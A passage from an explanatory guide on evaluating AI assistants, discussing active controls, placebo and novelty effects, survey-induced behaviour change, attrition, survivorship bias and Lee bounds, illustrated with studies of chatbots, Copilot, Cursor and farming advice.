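One remedy is an *active control*, a comparison group that receives a similar experience without the ingredient under test, chosen to produce the same politeness and expectations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, used one in a trial of personal advice (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

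The trial had 2,302 participants, chosen to be representative of the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The control group spent the same time talking to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered questions about the advice and their well-being.

Of those who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice, but so did 59.5% of those who had chatted about hobbies, a difference of 16 points. Without that comparison, the 75.6% looks like strong evidence of influence. It is similar to the 70% of FarmerChat users who said they had applied its advice.

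The 59.5% may have been telling the truth. GPT-4o offered suggestions even in conversations about hobbies, about 0.4 per exchange, and someone who talked about photography may well have tried a tip. Such advice is probably easier to follow than advice about a marriage. But all of these figures are self-reported, and Luettgau and colleagues warn that participants may have misremembered or tried to look good.

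The trial also casts doubt on a common argument for believing user reports, that the people who acted on the advice were the ones who felt better. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the advice had made them feel better. Those who said they had followed the advice gave ratings about one point higher than those who had not, both among people who had discussed a personal matter and among people who had talked about hobbies. Followers' well-being had also improved more in both groups.

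Following almost any advice may do people good. Or people who follow advice may already have been ready to change something in their lives. Luettgau and colleagues raise a third possibility, that people who believe the researchers expect positive answers are more inclined to say both that they followed advice and that they feel better. The trial randomised what people talked about, but not whether they followed the advice, so it cannot separate these explanations.

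In the randomised comparison, personal advice brought no lasting benefit over talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. After two to three weeks, they scored 0.02 lower, with an uncertainty range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

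These questionnaires rely on self-report, but they do not ask for an opinion of the AI. The active control makes them more trustworthy because both groups dealt with the same researchers and model for the same length of time. Any wish to please, and any lift from talking to a friendly machine, should therefore have been similar in both groups and largely cancelled out. People who brought a real problem may have expected more from the conversation, but that would have tended to favour the advice group, which still did no better.

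However, the control group also talked to GPT-4o, about hobbies, so the trial shows only that personal advice brought no lasting benefit compared with talking about hobbies. If both kinds of conversation had raised or lowered well-being by the same amount, the trial would have found no difference between the groups. Well-being in both groups was back at roughly its starting level by the end, but without a third group that had no conversations, the trial can't show whether talking to the AI helped.

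### An AI that did not exist

A placebo effect is harder to remove than politeness, because it can change the measured outcome. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) tested for one with a fake AI. Participants wore electrodes on their fingers and each completed 400 trials. In each trial, a letter appeared for a twentieth of a second, and they pressed a key to show which of two letters they had seen. For half of the trials, the screen showed that an AI was active, and participants believed it was adjusting the pace to their stress and performance. For the other half, the screen showed that it was switched off. There was no AI, and the pace was random throughout.

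The 64 participants estimated their scores before and after the task. Averaged across both estimates, they expected or believed they had 142 out of 200 answers right with the AI and 130 without it. Their real scores were about 180 and 179. They also reacted slightly faster when they thought the AI was on, in 604 milliseconds instead of 611. Practice made a bigger difference, since they were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

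Participants' belief in the AI also persisted despite warnings. Kloft and colleagues told about half of the participants that the system was unreliable and had made earlier users slower and more stressed, but these participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, even people who had to prove they understood this warning expected the AI to make them faster, although they no longer expected it to make them more accurate.

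Belief may not have caused the small improvement in performance. After the researchers revealed the trick, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. Another 27 said they had had some doubts, and 10 said they had not believed in it at all. Yet the improvement did not vary with what people said they had believed. A placebo effect would be expected to be larger among those who believed, unless some of the doubts came only with hindsight. Participants may instead have tried a little harder whenever the researchers' system was supposedly running, which would make the improvement a demand effect.

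*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes an earlier experiment with word puzzles, in which a sham AI did not change the number of errors participants made. But they expected it to improve their performance, and afterwards they still believed it had.

In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, Welsch told FCAI that many studies may have been skewed in favour of AI. This is plausible for studies that rely on ratings. But a placebo gain of about 1% in speed is too small to explain the effects on measured performance in trials of real assistants, such as the 19% slowdown in METR's trial. Placebo effects could be larger in work that leaves more room for effort than pressing a key.

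### When a survey changes what farmers buy

Just interviewing people can change their behaviour more than many advice services do. Treurniet (2021), in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, studied 2,572 members of farmers' groups in Kenya. Researchers had randomly chosen some of them for a long interview about their farms. A few weeks later, all the groups could buy Aflasafe, a product that protects maize from a poison produced by mould, at half price. Staff recorded who bought it, so the results do not depend on farmers' own reports.

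The interview raised the share of farmers who bought Aflasafe by 9.2 percentage points. Only nine of up to 158 questions were about aflatoxin, the poison Aflasafe is meant to reduce, or ways to prevent it, and none asked whether the farmer intended to buy anything. By comparison, the text messages about lime raised purchases by about 2 points, although the product and the way farmers bought it were different.

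Treurniet cannot say why the interview had this effect. The questions may have reminded farmers of a danger they already knew about, farmers may have taken them as a sign that the researchers approved of prevention, or they may have felt watched. A trial in which everyone has the same interview still makes a fair comparison, but its results may apply only to people who have been interviewed. The Kenyan project also offered some villages a higher price for safe maize. This led farmers who had not been interviewed to buy more Aflasafe and had much less effect on those who had, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

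An evaluation of a farming chatbot could run into the same problem. If interviewers begin by asking every farmer about soil tests and pest control, farmers in the control group may find out about them elsewhere, and the chatbot will seem to add little. Evaluators could check for this by interviewing only a random subset of each group and comparing their purchases with those of the farmers who weren't interviewed.

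### Seeds without labels

A farmer can act on his beliefs in more ways than someone pressing a key, such as by choosing which plot to use and how often to weed it. In *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies*, Bulte, Beekman and colleagues (2014) measured how much this matters in two side-by-side trials in Tanzania. In both, they randomly gave farmers either modern or traditional cowpea seed. Farmers in the first trial knew which type they had. The second trial was *double-blind*, so neither the farmers nor the people who handed out the seed knew.

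In the open trial, modern seeds seemed clearly better. In the double-blind trial, farmers with either kind of seed harvested about as much as the open-trial farmers who knew they had modern seeds. Only the farmers who knew they had traditional seeds harvested much less. Bulte and colleagues concluded that differences in effort explained the entire effect in the open trial, and that the usual survey questions would have missed most of those differences. The harvests really did differ, so weighing the crop would not have shown that effort was the cause.

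The economist Berk Özler challenged this reading in the World Bank's *Mind Your Cowpeas and Cues*, which discusses a 2012 draft. Only 262 of the 600 households appeared in the harvest figures. The others had failed harvests or never planted the seeds, and what farmers knew about the seeds could easily have affected both outcomes. Özler therefore counted the missing households' harvests as zero, assuming that each of the four groups had started with 150 households.

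| Seeds | Average among farmers who harvested (kg) | Average with missing harvests as zero (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern, farmer knew | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Traditional, farmer knew | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| Modern, farmer did not know | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Traditional, farmer did not know | 9.4 | 3.5 |

In the first column of figures, the advantage of modern seeds falls from 2.7 kilograms to 0.5 when farmers do not know which seeds they have. In the second column, it falls from 1.1 to 0.7, so most of the advantage would come from the seeds themselves. Farmers with traditional seeds harvest the same amount whether or not they know which seeds they have. Effort still seems to matter, but only for farmers with modern seeds, who harvest slightly more when they know.

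The blinding was also imperfect. Sellers in the area coat modern seeds with a purple powder against insects, so the researchers put it on the traditional seeds too. Many farmers in the double-blind trial may have concluded they had modern seeds and farmed accordingly. The powder may also have protected the traditional seeds and narrowed the real difference between the two types.

The results of a later experiment fit Özler's figures better than they fit the original conclusion. Bulte, Di Falco and colleagues (2023) found in *Low-Quality Seeds, Labor Supply and Economic Returns* that improved seeds did raise harvests in Tanzania when farmers knew what they were planting. The gain was much smaller when farmers were unsure, mainly because they used their labour differently.

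Özler also objects to calling the farmers' response a bias. No government would hand out seeds without saying what they were, so the open trial measures what a real programme would achieve. By the same argument, if a farmer weeds more often because he trusts an AI assistant's advice, the extra maize is real, and an evaluator should count it after subtracting the value of his extra labour. The gain might not last, though, if his trust turns out to be misplaced.

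The argument is weaker if the gap arises because the control group does worse than it would have outside the trial. In the original analysis, the farmers who fell behind were those who knew they had been given the older seeds. Outside a trial, few people receive something they know is second best. Office workers who go without an AI licence while colleagues get one may likewise become discouraged, or they may work harder to show that they can manage without it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by giving the control group a good search tool and introducing it with the same enthusiasm. The trial will then measure how much better the assistant is than the search tool, which may be less than the assistant's benefit to someone who has neither.

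## Novelty, habituation and learning over time

When a tool is new, people try more of its features, forgive more of its mistakes and may take more care over the work they do with it. This *novelty effect* can raise measured outcomes as well as users' opinions. A farmer's first harvest with an app may really be larger, but the gain may overstate how much the app will help him in later years.

*Habituation* is a weaker response to the same thing after many repetitions. A user who explores a chatbot out of curiosity in the first week shows a novelty effect, while a user who gradually stops noticing the compliment at the start of every reply shows habituation. Both make results decline, so they are hard to tell apart in the data, but a developer can do more about habituation, for example by sending fewer alerts. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and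 Xu, 2018) mentions notifications, which people often respond to at first and later ignore or switch off.

*Learning* has the opposite effect. Someone who doesn't yet know what to ask an assistant, or which of its answers to check, gets less from it than she will later, so an early evaluation underestimates its benefit.

Results can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the user's experience. The company may replace the underlying model halfway through a trial. Or the season may change, so that a farming chatbot launched at sowing time seems to lose its appeal a month later, when farmers have fewer decisions to make. (The lime messages in Kenya are a different case, because their effect faded among farmers who stopped receiving them.)

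An early rise in use may not reflect enthusiasm. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on the Microsoft News homepage in which a button was changed to open a mail program instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people were clicking repeatedly because they expected the old website. Microsoft stopped the experiment.

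### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked people's opinions of an AI over 20 conversations. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

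The researchers varied how hard the model tried to form a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows interest in the user's life. They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations while it processed text. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal and distant. They used five settings, from −1 to +1, with the ordinary model at 0. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can override them. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly changed.

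Participants were randomly assigned a setting, a topic (personal matters or government policy), and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

At the first session, the warm models scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement. By the twentieth, their lead had shrunk to 4 points. Only about half of this change looks like a novelty effect wearing off. Ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in total, while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 in total. Some participants may have needed time to appreciate a chatbot that focused on the task.

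Boredom among people who later dropped out cannot explain much of this, because 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions. But Kirk and colleagues paid participants to keep going, and outside a study, someone who had lost interest might have stopped using the model.

Participants rated the warm and cold models as almost equally helpful, with an average difference of 0.2 points, and this gap did not change detectably over the month. The novelty of a friendly manner therefore made people like the model more, but did not make them judge it more useful. An evaluator with only a week would do better to ask about helpfulness than about enjoyment.

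Ratings of helpfulness can change over time, however. Among people who discussed personal matters, they fell by 0.28 points per session, or roughly 5 points over the month. Stable ratings can also be wrong throughout, as programmers' estimates of their own speed were in METR's trial.

### Wanting more without feeling better

While the warm models became less engaging, participants grew more attached. Each Friday they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. The ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may reflect the approaching loss of access more than a steadily growing bond. Over the same month, participants came to feel less understood by the model. Those who had talked to a warm model also intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points out of 100.

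None of this came with better emotional or social health, which the researchers scored by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Warm and cold models differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals make a large benefit or harm from the model's warmth unlikely, at least for an average adult over four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy.

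That last difference could mean that the personal conversations did harm or that the policy conversations did good. To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a parallel study, who had a single session with the model and answered the questionnaires again a month later. People who had discussed personal matters for four weeks had about the same emotional health as the single-session group, while those who had discussed policy were slightly better off. This suggests that the personal conversations neither helped nor harmed. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people willing to commit to 20 sessions may lead more settled lives.

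In this trial, people could want more conversations even though they found them less engaging than at first and their health had not measurably improved. This complicates evaluation because continued demand is usually a sign of value, and a company could reasonably take it as evidence that the conversations were doing people good.

### Five days of relationship advice

Users' opinions of an assistant can also improve with use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study published in September 2026, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first was given no information about the user, the second was given summaries of earlier conversations, and the third was given a profile based on a long questionnaire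 that all participants had filled in beforehand. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

With each session, participants rated the chatbot as more useful and more competent, and felt closer to it. Usefulness ratings rose by 0.14 points a session. Over the week, the total rise was about half of the typical day-to-day variation in one person's ratings. The rise was similar for all three versions of the chatbot, so personalisation did not cause it. Dissatisfied people leaving can't explain it either, because the analysis includes only those who stayed to the end.

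Participants may have learned how to get better answers, or they may have come to like the tool as it became familiar. The topic also changed every day, which could itself produce a trend if everyone took the topics in the same order. The study had no comparison group that did something else for five days, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also did not measure whether anyone's relationships improved.

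After the first session, users of both personalised versions were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than users of the plain one, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with the questionnaire profile. The gap for the questionnaire version then shrank by about 0.05 points a session, so roughly half of it remained by the fifth day. A one-day test of that version would have shown a gap about twice as large as the one at the end of the week.

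Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a model seems to know them before they have built any rapport. This cannot explain the gap for the version with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that the two personalised versions had different instructions from the plain one, which could have made their advice less appealing. The evidence that the gap narrowed is also weak, because the result only just passed the usual 5% threshold and the analysis did not correct for the number of outcomes tested.

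### Months of use at work

Four weeks may be too short to show what happens once an assistant becomes part of a job. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) ran a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*. A randomly chosen half received a licence. Microsoft's software recorded how the workers spent their time, so the results do not depend on anyone's estimate of the time saved.

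Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 hours a week less on email than the control group, and this saving appeared in the first month and lasted throughout the trial. Over the same period, the share of them who used Copilot at least once a week fell from 55% in the first weeks and settled at about 37% by the last two months. The people who stopped using it had probably been trying it out of curiosity and saving little time. An evaluator who looked only at use would have concluded that a third of the effect was novelty.

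Dillon and colleagues also estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours a week. This figure assumes that everyone else with a licence saved nothing, so it is too high if occasional users saved some time. The software counted time on email only while people had messages open in Outlook, so it may have missed some of the email work of people who asked Copilot for a summary in another program. The trial found no change in time spent in meetings, even though people used Copilot most in meetings.

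*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging trend in programmers' output. It compares 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as much code as expected, but this gain had disappeared after two months. The code remained about 42% more complex on a standard measure, and an automatic checker raised about 30% more warnings about it.

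Complicated code is harder to change, so it could have slowed the developers down. But the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to triple to cancel out the benefit of Cursor, and it rose by much less. They think many developers probably tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's settings files.

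That last comparison is less convincing than it sounds, because developers are more likely to edit a settings file in months when they are busy with the project anyway. A developer may also install a new tool at the start of a burst of work that would have ended after two months with or without Cursor. He et al. chose comparison projects with similar activity over the previous six months, but that does not rule out a burst that was about to begin. Today's tools are also far more capable than the version of Cursor they studied.

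Other results point towards lasting benefits. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of a call centre whose staff had an AI assistant. During outages, staff who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. This suggests that they had learned from its advice. A comparison of work with and without the assistant on the same day would miss this benefit.

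*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) tested AI self-modelling, which presents people with an improved version of themselves to encourage them to exercise. In the last week of the one-month study, participants who received it still outperformed the control group. Their lead was about 70% larger than in the first week for wall-sits and 90% larger for crunches, but the growth could be due to chance.

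### How a short trial can choose the wrong assistant

A short trial can rank two tools in the wrong order because some effects fade and others grow. Suppose an office tests two assistants against a control group and measures how many minutes a day each one saves. Assistant A is charming and easy to use, while Assistant B is plain and people need practice to benefit much from it. The figures in the table are invented.

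| Minutes saved per day | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting gain | 10 | 16 |
| Added by novelty in week 1 | +8 | +2 |
| Lost to inexperience in week 1 | −1 | −8 |
| **Result of a one-week trial** | **17** | **10** |
| **Result after six months** | **10** | **16** |

The one-week trial favours A by 7 minutes, and the six-month trial favours B by 6. Both trials measure time accurately and have a proper control group. If the results changed at a steady rate over the ten weeks after the first trial, B would not overtake A until the sixth of those weeks, so even a one-month trial would still favour A.

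The six-month figures assume that people keep using B. If half the staff found it frustrating and gave it up in the first week, the average saving across everyone offered B would be 8 minutes, and A would be the better purchase. First impressions can therefore matter even when they are a poor guide to how much a tool helps people who master it.

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest check is to measure the same outcome several times and see whether the difference between the two groups has settled. Chen and colleagues built a tool for LinkedIn to automate this. It fits a curve to the daily effects over a week and flags a possible novelty effect if the curve moves steadily in one direction, fits the data closely and has a clear gap between its highest and lowest days. They warn that an experiment that starts on a weekend can produce the same pattern because people behave differently on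 weekdays.

Stable ratings are reassuring only if a study has enough participants and lasts long enough. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), a pilot study of a clinical assistant, asked 28 physicians to rate the assistant daily for five days. Only 10 did so on all five days, and their ratings showed no significant trend. Five days was too short to detect a novelty effect that took a month to fade, and 10 physicians were too few to detect a moderate decline.

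Repeated measurement also fails when two changes cancel out. A better design gives people the tool at different times. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign participants to start using the tool immediately, start later or go without it. The outcome is the number of reports each person finishes in a month.

| Group | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in March | 12 | 13 |
| Starts in September | 10 | 15 |
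| No assistant | 10 | 11 |

The group that started in March is 2 reports ahead of the control group in both March and September, but people who start in September are 4 ahead that month. In September, both groups with the assistant have the same version of it and the same workload, and they differ only in experience. The effect of experience is therefore 13 − 15 = −2 reports, so novelty or habituation has reduced the early group's output by 2 reports a month. The early group's lead looks stable because the effect on newcomers rose from 2 reports to 4 over the same period, which offset the decline. The company may have improved the assistant, or it may suit September's work better.

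This comparison gives only the net effect of experience. If fading novelty removed 5 reports and learning added 3, the result would also be −2. Researchers can isolate what people have learned by giving both groups the same treatment at the end. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this. The company showed two groups of users different advertisements for several months, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from their earlier experience. These studies found that users who see poor advertisements learn to ignore them, even though short tests might suggest that more advertisements bring in more money. Google then roughly halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years.

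The equivalent for an AI assistant would be to take it away from everyone for a week, or give it to everyone, and compare people who have used it for months with people who have not. The outages at the call centre created a similar comparison by accident. Hohnhold and colleagues prefer such designs to statistical adjustment because they found it practically impossible to model all the seasonal and technical changes that can alter an effect over several months, especially when the change due to experience is small.

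When everyone has started at the same time, researchers can use difference-in-differences with the first period of the trial as the baseline. Cole and Fernando's 2016 draft uses difference-in-differences too. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend this approach because it needs no special design and detects changes in users' behaviour with fewer people. It does not help if the tool is more useful in some seasons than in others, as sowing advice is.

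The method that takes the least work is to compare new users with experienced ones in a company's existing records, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. Suppose an assistant saves half of its users 20 minutes a day from the first day and saves the other half nothing. Within a month, those who gain nothing stop using it. New users then save 10 minutes a day on average and experienced users save 20, so practice seems to have doubled the savings even though nobody has learned anything. Comparing the experienced users with their own first week would show that they saved 20 minutes then too, but it would leave out the people who stopped using the assistant.

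## Who is left to answer: attrition and selection

Comparing new users with experienced ones is misleading because some people have stopped using the assistant. Evaluations also lose people who never take it up, who use it but ignore the survey, or who leave a trial before researchers measure their outcome.

All of these losses can be large. In a trial of a workplace mental-health app, described in *Effectiveness and Lessons Learned From an Occupational E-Mental Health Intervention*, only 34% of the group offered the app became active users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) twice surveyed 439 users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters and other personas. By the second survey, about a year after the first, 108 had stopped using it. When METR emailed technical workers in early 2026 to ask what AI added to their work, about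 2% replied. Across 169 trials of mental-health apps, Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* that an average of 28% of people in the app groups had dropped out by the end of treatment.

People can stop using a tool without leaving the trial. Someone who deletes a chatbot after two days can still fill in a questionnaire a month later, and the intention-to-treat analysis should include her answer. If researchers stop contacting people who stop using the tool, they lose answers from many of those it suited least.

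### Surveys of people who stayed

People who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, so a survey of active users overrepresents people who like it. Statisticians call this *survivorship bias*. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant and it helps 300 of them. If 90% of those 300 and 20% of the other 700 keep using it, it will have 270 + 140 = 410 active users. If they all answer honestly, 66% will say that the assistant helps them, although it helped only 30% of the people who tried it.

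The score can even rise because the assistant gets worse. If it becomes so irritating that, among the people it doesn't help, only 5% keep using it, there will be 270 + 35 = 305 active users, and 89% of them will say it helps. A company tracking this score would see a big improvement even though the assistant had helped nobody new.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, sent professional software engineers two questionnaires six months apart. Both began by asking whether the engineer currently used an AI coding assistant, and anyone who said no went straight to the end. An engineer who stopped using these tools between the rounds therefore had no chance to explain why. Of the 158 eligible people in the first round, 95 completed both.

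The engineers viewed their own productivity positively throughout, as one would expect from people who had chosen to keep using the tools. But they also reported that their concentration and mental effort were suffering. Selection makes these complaints more convincing, because the engineers who found the tools most tiring had the most reason to stop using them and drop out of the sample.

### What the missing answers could change

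Suppose a charity offers a tool to 1,000 people and surveys them all. It gets 400 answers, and 280 of these people say the tool helped. That is 70% of the answers. If the tool helped none of the 600 who didn't answer, it helped 280 people in all, or 28%. If it helped all of them, it helped 880, or 88%. These are *worst-case bounds*, and they require no assumption about the missing people. In general, if a share *r* of people answer and a share *p* of those say yes, then

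*rp* ≤ share of everyone who would say yes ≤ *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The range is as wide as the share of people who did not respond, here 60 percentage points. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it.

Usage records can distinguish among the 600 people who didn't answer the survey. For example, they might show that 250 never opened the tool, 150 tried it and quit, and 200 still use it.

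| Assumption about the missing people | Lowest share helped | Highest share helped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 88% |
| The tool did not help those who never opened it | 28% | 63% |
| It did not help those who quit either | 28% | 48% |

It is nearly always safe to assume that people who never opened the tool got no benefit from it. That assumption is riskier for people who quit, because someone may learn what she needs in a week and then stop using the tool. The charity could also pick 60 of the 600 at random and keep trying until it reaches nearly all of them. If 12 of the 60 said the tool had helped, the best estimate for all 600 would be 120, bringing the total to 400 people, or 40%.

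The FarmerChat survey in Kenya had a response rate of 19%, and 70% of respondents said they had recently applied the advice. Among everyone the interviewers tried to reach, the share would be 13% if no nonrespondents had applied it and 94% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely. If nonrespondents had applied advice half as often as respondents, the true figure would be about 42% rather than 70%, though that would still be a good result for a free app.

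A low response rate doesn't show which way the answers are biased. METR's own staff and their contacts responded to its survey at a far higher rate than the people it emailed. The staff gave low estimates of their gains, which would pull the average down. Among the people METR emailed, those who are excited about AI may be the most likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it, which would push the average up.

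In the Character.AI survey, 743 of the 1,182 people who answered the first time did not answer the second. Most were missing because they had left Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them, rather than because they had lost interest in chatbots. About 704 had stopped using the site, so the researchers could not contact them. Only about 40 were still on the site and did not take part.

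Heavier chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the follow-up survey. Average well-being among respondents could therefore fall between the surveys even if nobody's life had changed. Heavier users were also less likely to quit, so the quit rate of a quarter among respondents may be too high for the original group. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences with a statistical model of who answers, but they acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from factors they did not measure.

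### Who leaves trials of chatbots and health apps

A trial compares two groups, so it matters whether they lose people at different rates, which is called *differential attrition*. The table below includes three trials. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to reduce distress after a breakup. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for three weeks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day.

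| Trial | When measured | Lost from group with the tool | Lost from comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 169 mental-health app trials | About 6 weeks | 28% | 24% |
| Breakup chatbot | 7 days | 35% | 31% |
| Companion chatbot | 21 days | 13% | 17% |
| Giving up AI assistants | End of the two weeks | 26% (one day without AI) | 14% (two weeks without AI) |

Longer studies can lose nearly all their participants. *Effects, Acceptability, and Use* describes a trial of an app to reduce drinking among young people in the Netherlands. Of the 4,795 participants, 63% had left within a week and 96% by week 33. Heavier drinkers were more likely to leave.

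People who leave mental-health trials also tend to start out worse off. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a trial in which 51 of 285 participants were missing a month after it ended. They had averaged 9.6 on a depression questionnaire at the start, compared with 7.0 for those who stayed. Significantly more of them came from the chatbot group. If the two groups began at the same size, the reported test result implies that the chatbot group lost roughly 27% and the control group 9%.

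With losses like these, the remaining chatbot users would look about half a point less depressed than the control group even if the chatbot did nothing, assuming the leavers in both groups were alike. Researchers can remove this error by adjusting for everyone's starting score, but they cannot adjust for what happened later. If people left because the chatbot upset them, the questionnaires of those who stayed would not show it.

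People may also leave because they have recovered. *Cerina*, a report on a small trial of an anxiety app for students, mentions both possibilities. Its analysis of the students who finished gave a different result from its analysis of everyone assigned to a group. *Cerina* concludes that students dropped out completely at random, but a statistical test can only fail to find a pattern in what the researchers measured. Kraiss and colleagues judged just 47% of the trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias from dropout.

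Good design doesn't always prevent uneven dropout. Zhao and colleagues asked their control group to give up AI for a day, partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but the rates still differed by almost 12 percentage points. Money may explain the gap, since people could earn a bonus of $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. The people who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations. This estimate remained similar when the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled those who had left. That is somewhat reassuring, but the effect is small and the weighting could only reflect what the researchers knew about participants.

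### Lee bounds

Researchers can also work out how far differential attrition could have changed a result. In an invented trial, 1,000 people get an assistant and 1,000 do not. At the end, 900 of the first group answer, and 540 of them (60%) are doing well. In the control group, 800 answer, and 400 of them (50%) are doing well. The simple difference is 10 points, but worst-case bounds on the effect for all participants run from −6 points to +24, so they don't show whether the assistant helped.

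*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) gives a method that usually produces a narrower range. It assumes *monotonicity*, which here means that getting the assistant may lead some people to answer but never deters anyone who would have answered without it. The 800 people who answered in the control group would then have answered with the assistant too. Because the assistant was assigned at random, the group that got it should also contain about 800 people who would answer either way. The remaining 100 respondents in that group answered only because they got the assistant.

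Nobody can tell who those 100 are, but there are two extreme cases:

- All 100 are doing well. Removing them leaves 440 of 800, or 55%, and the effect is 5 points.
- None of the 100 is doing well. Removing them leaves 540 of 800, or 67.5%, and the effect is 17.5 points.

The effect therefore lies between 5 and 17.5 points, before allowing for chance. These limits, known as *Lee bounds*, apply only to people who would have answered whichever group they were in, not to the other fifth of participants, whom the assistant may have helped less or even harmed.

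Monotonicity also can't be tested with data on who got the assistant, who answered and how they did. It could easily be false, because an assistant might make some people grateful enough to answer a survey and others annoyed enough to ignore it. In the example, only 100 people in the assistant group didn't answer, so the assistant kept at most 100 people from answering. Allowing for this possibility, with a method that Lee credits to Zhang and Rubin, widens the range to between −9 and +34 points.

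If both groups lose the same share of people and monotonicity holds, there is nobody to remove and the simple comparison is fair. Without monotonicity, the two groups may have lost different kinds of people even if they lost equal shares, so the similar dropout rates in the breakup trial don't rule out bias. Lee suggests checking whether the people who remain in the two groups had similar characteristics at the start.

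Lee developed the method to study whether the Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised their hourly wages. Only people with jobs have wages, and more than 40% of those studied had no job when the study ended after four years. Worst-case bounds on the effect ran from about −75% to +80%. Lee's method narrowed the range to between −3.7% and +11.2%.

Even a modest gap in dropout can matter. On average, the app trials reviewed by Kraiss and colleagues kept 72% of the app group and 76% of the comparison group. Lee's method would remove about 6% of the people who remained in the comparison group. If symptoms follow a bell curve, this could move the estimate by about 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. An app that seemed to reduce symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations could really reduce them by anywhere from 0.18 to 0.42.

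When attrition differs greatly between groups, Lee bounds may be too wide to be useful. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment at a training day where some participants learned and followed a set procedure for working with AI. On the last task, 55% of this group produced no document, compared with 37% of the control group. Applying Lee bounds means discarding the best or worst 29% of the control group's documents.

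Testing the extreme case that would weaken a finding is sometimes enough to check it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 85 people with AI help and 83 without it remained in the analysis. The researchers removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, which could only make AI look better. That group still solved fewer test problems, 78% compared with 89%, so those two people cannot account for the result.

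### Developers who would not work without AI

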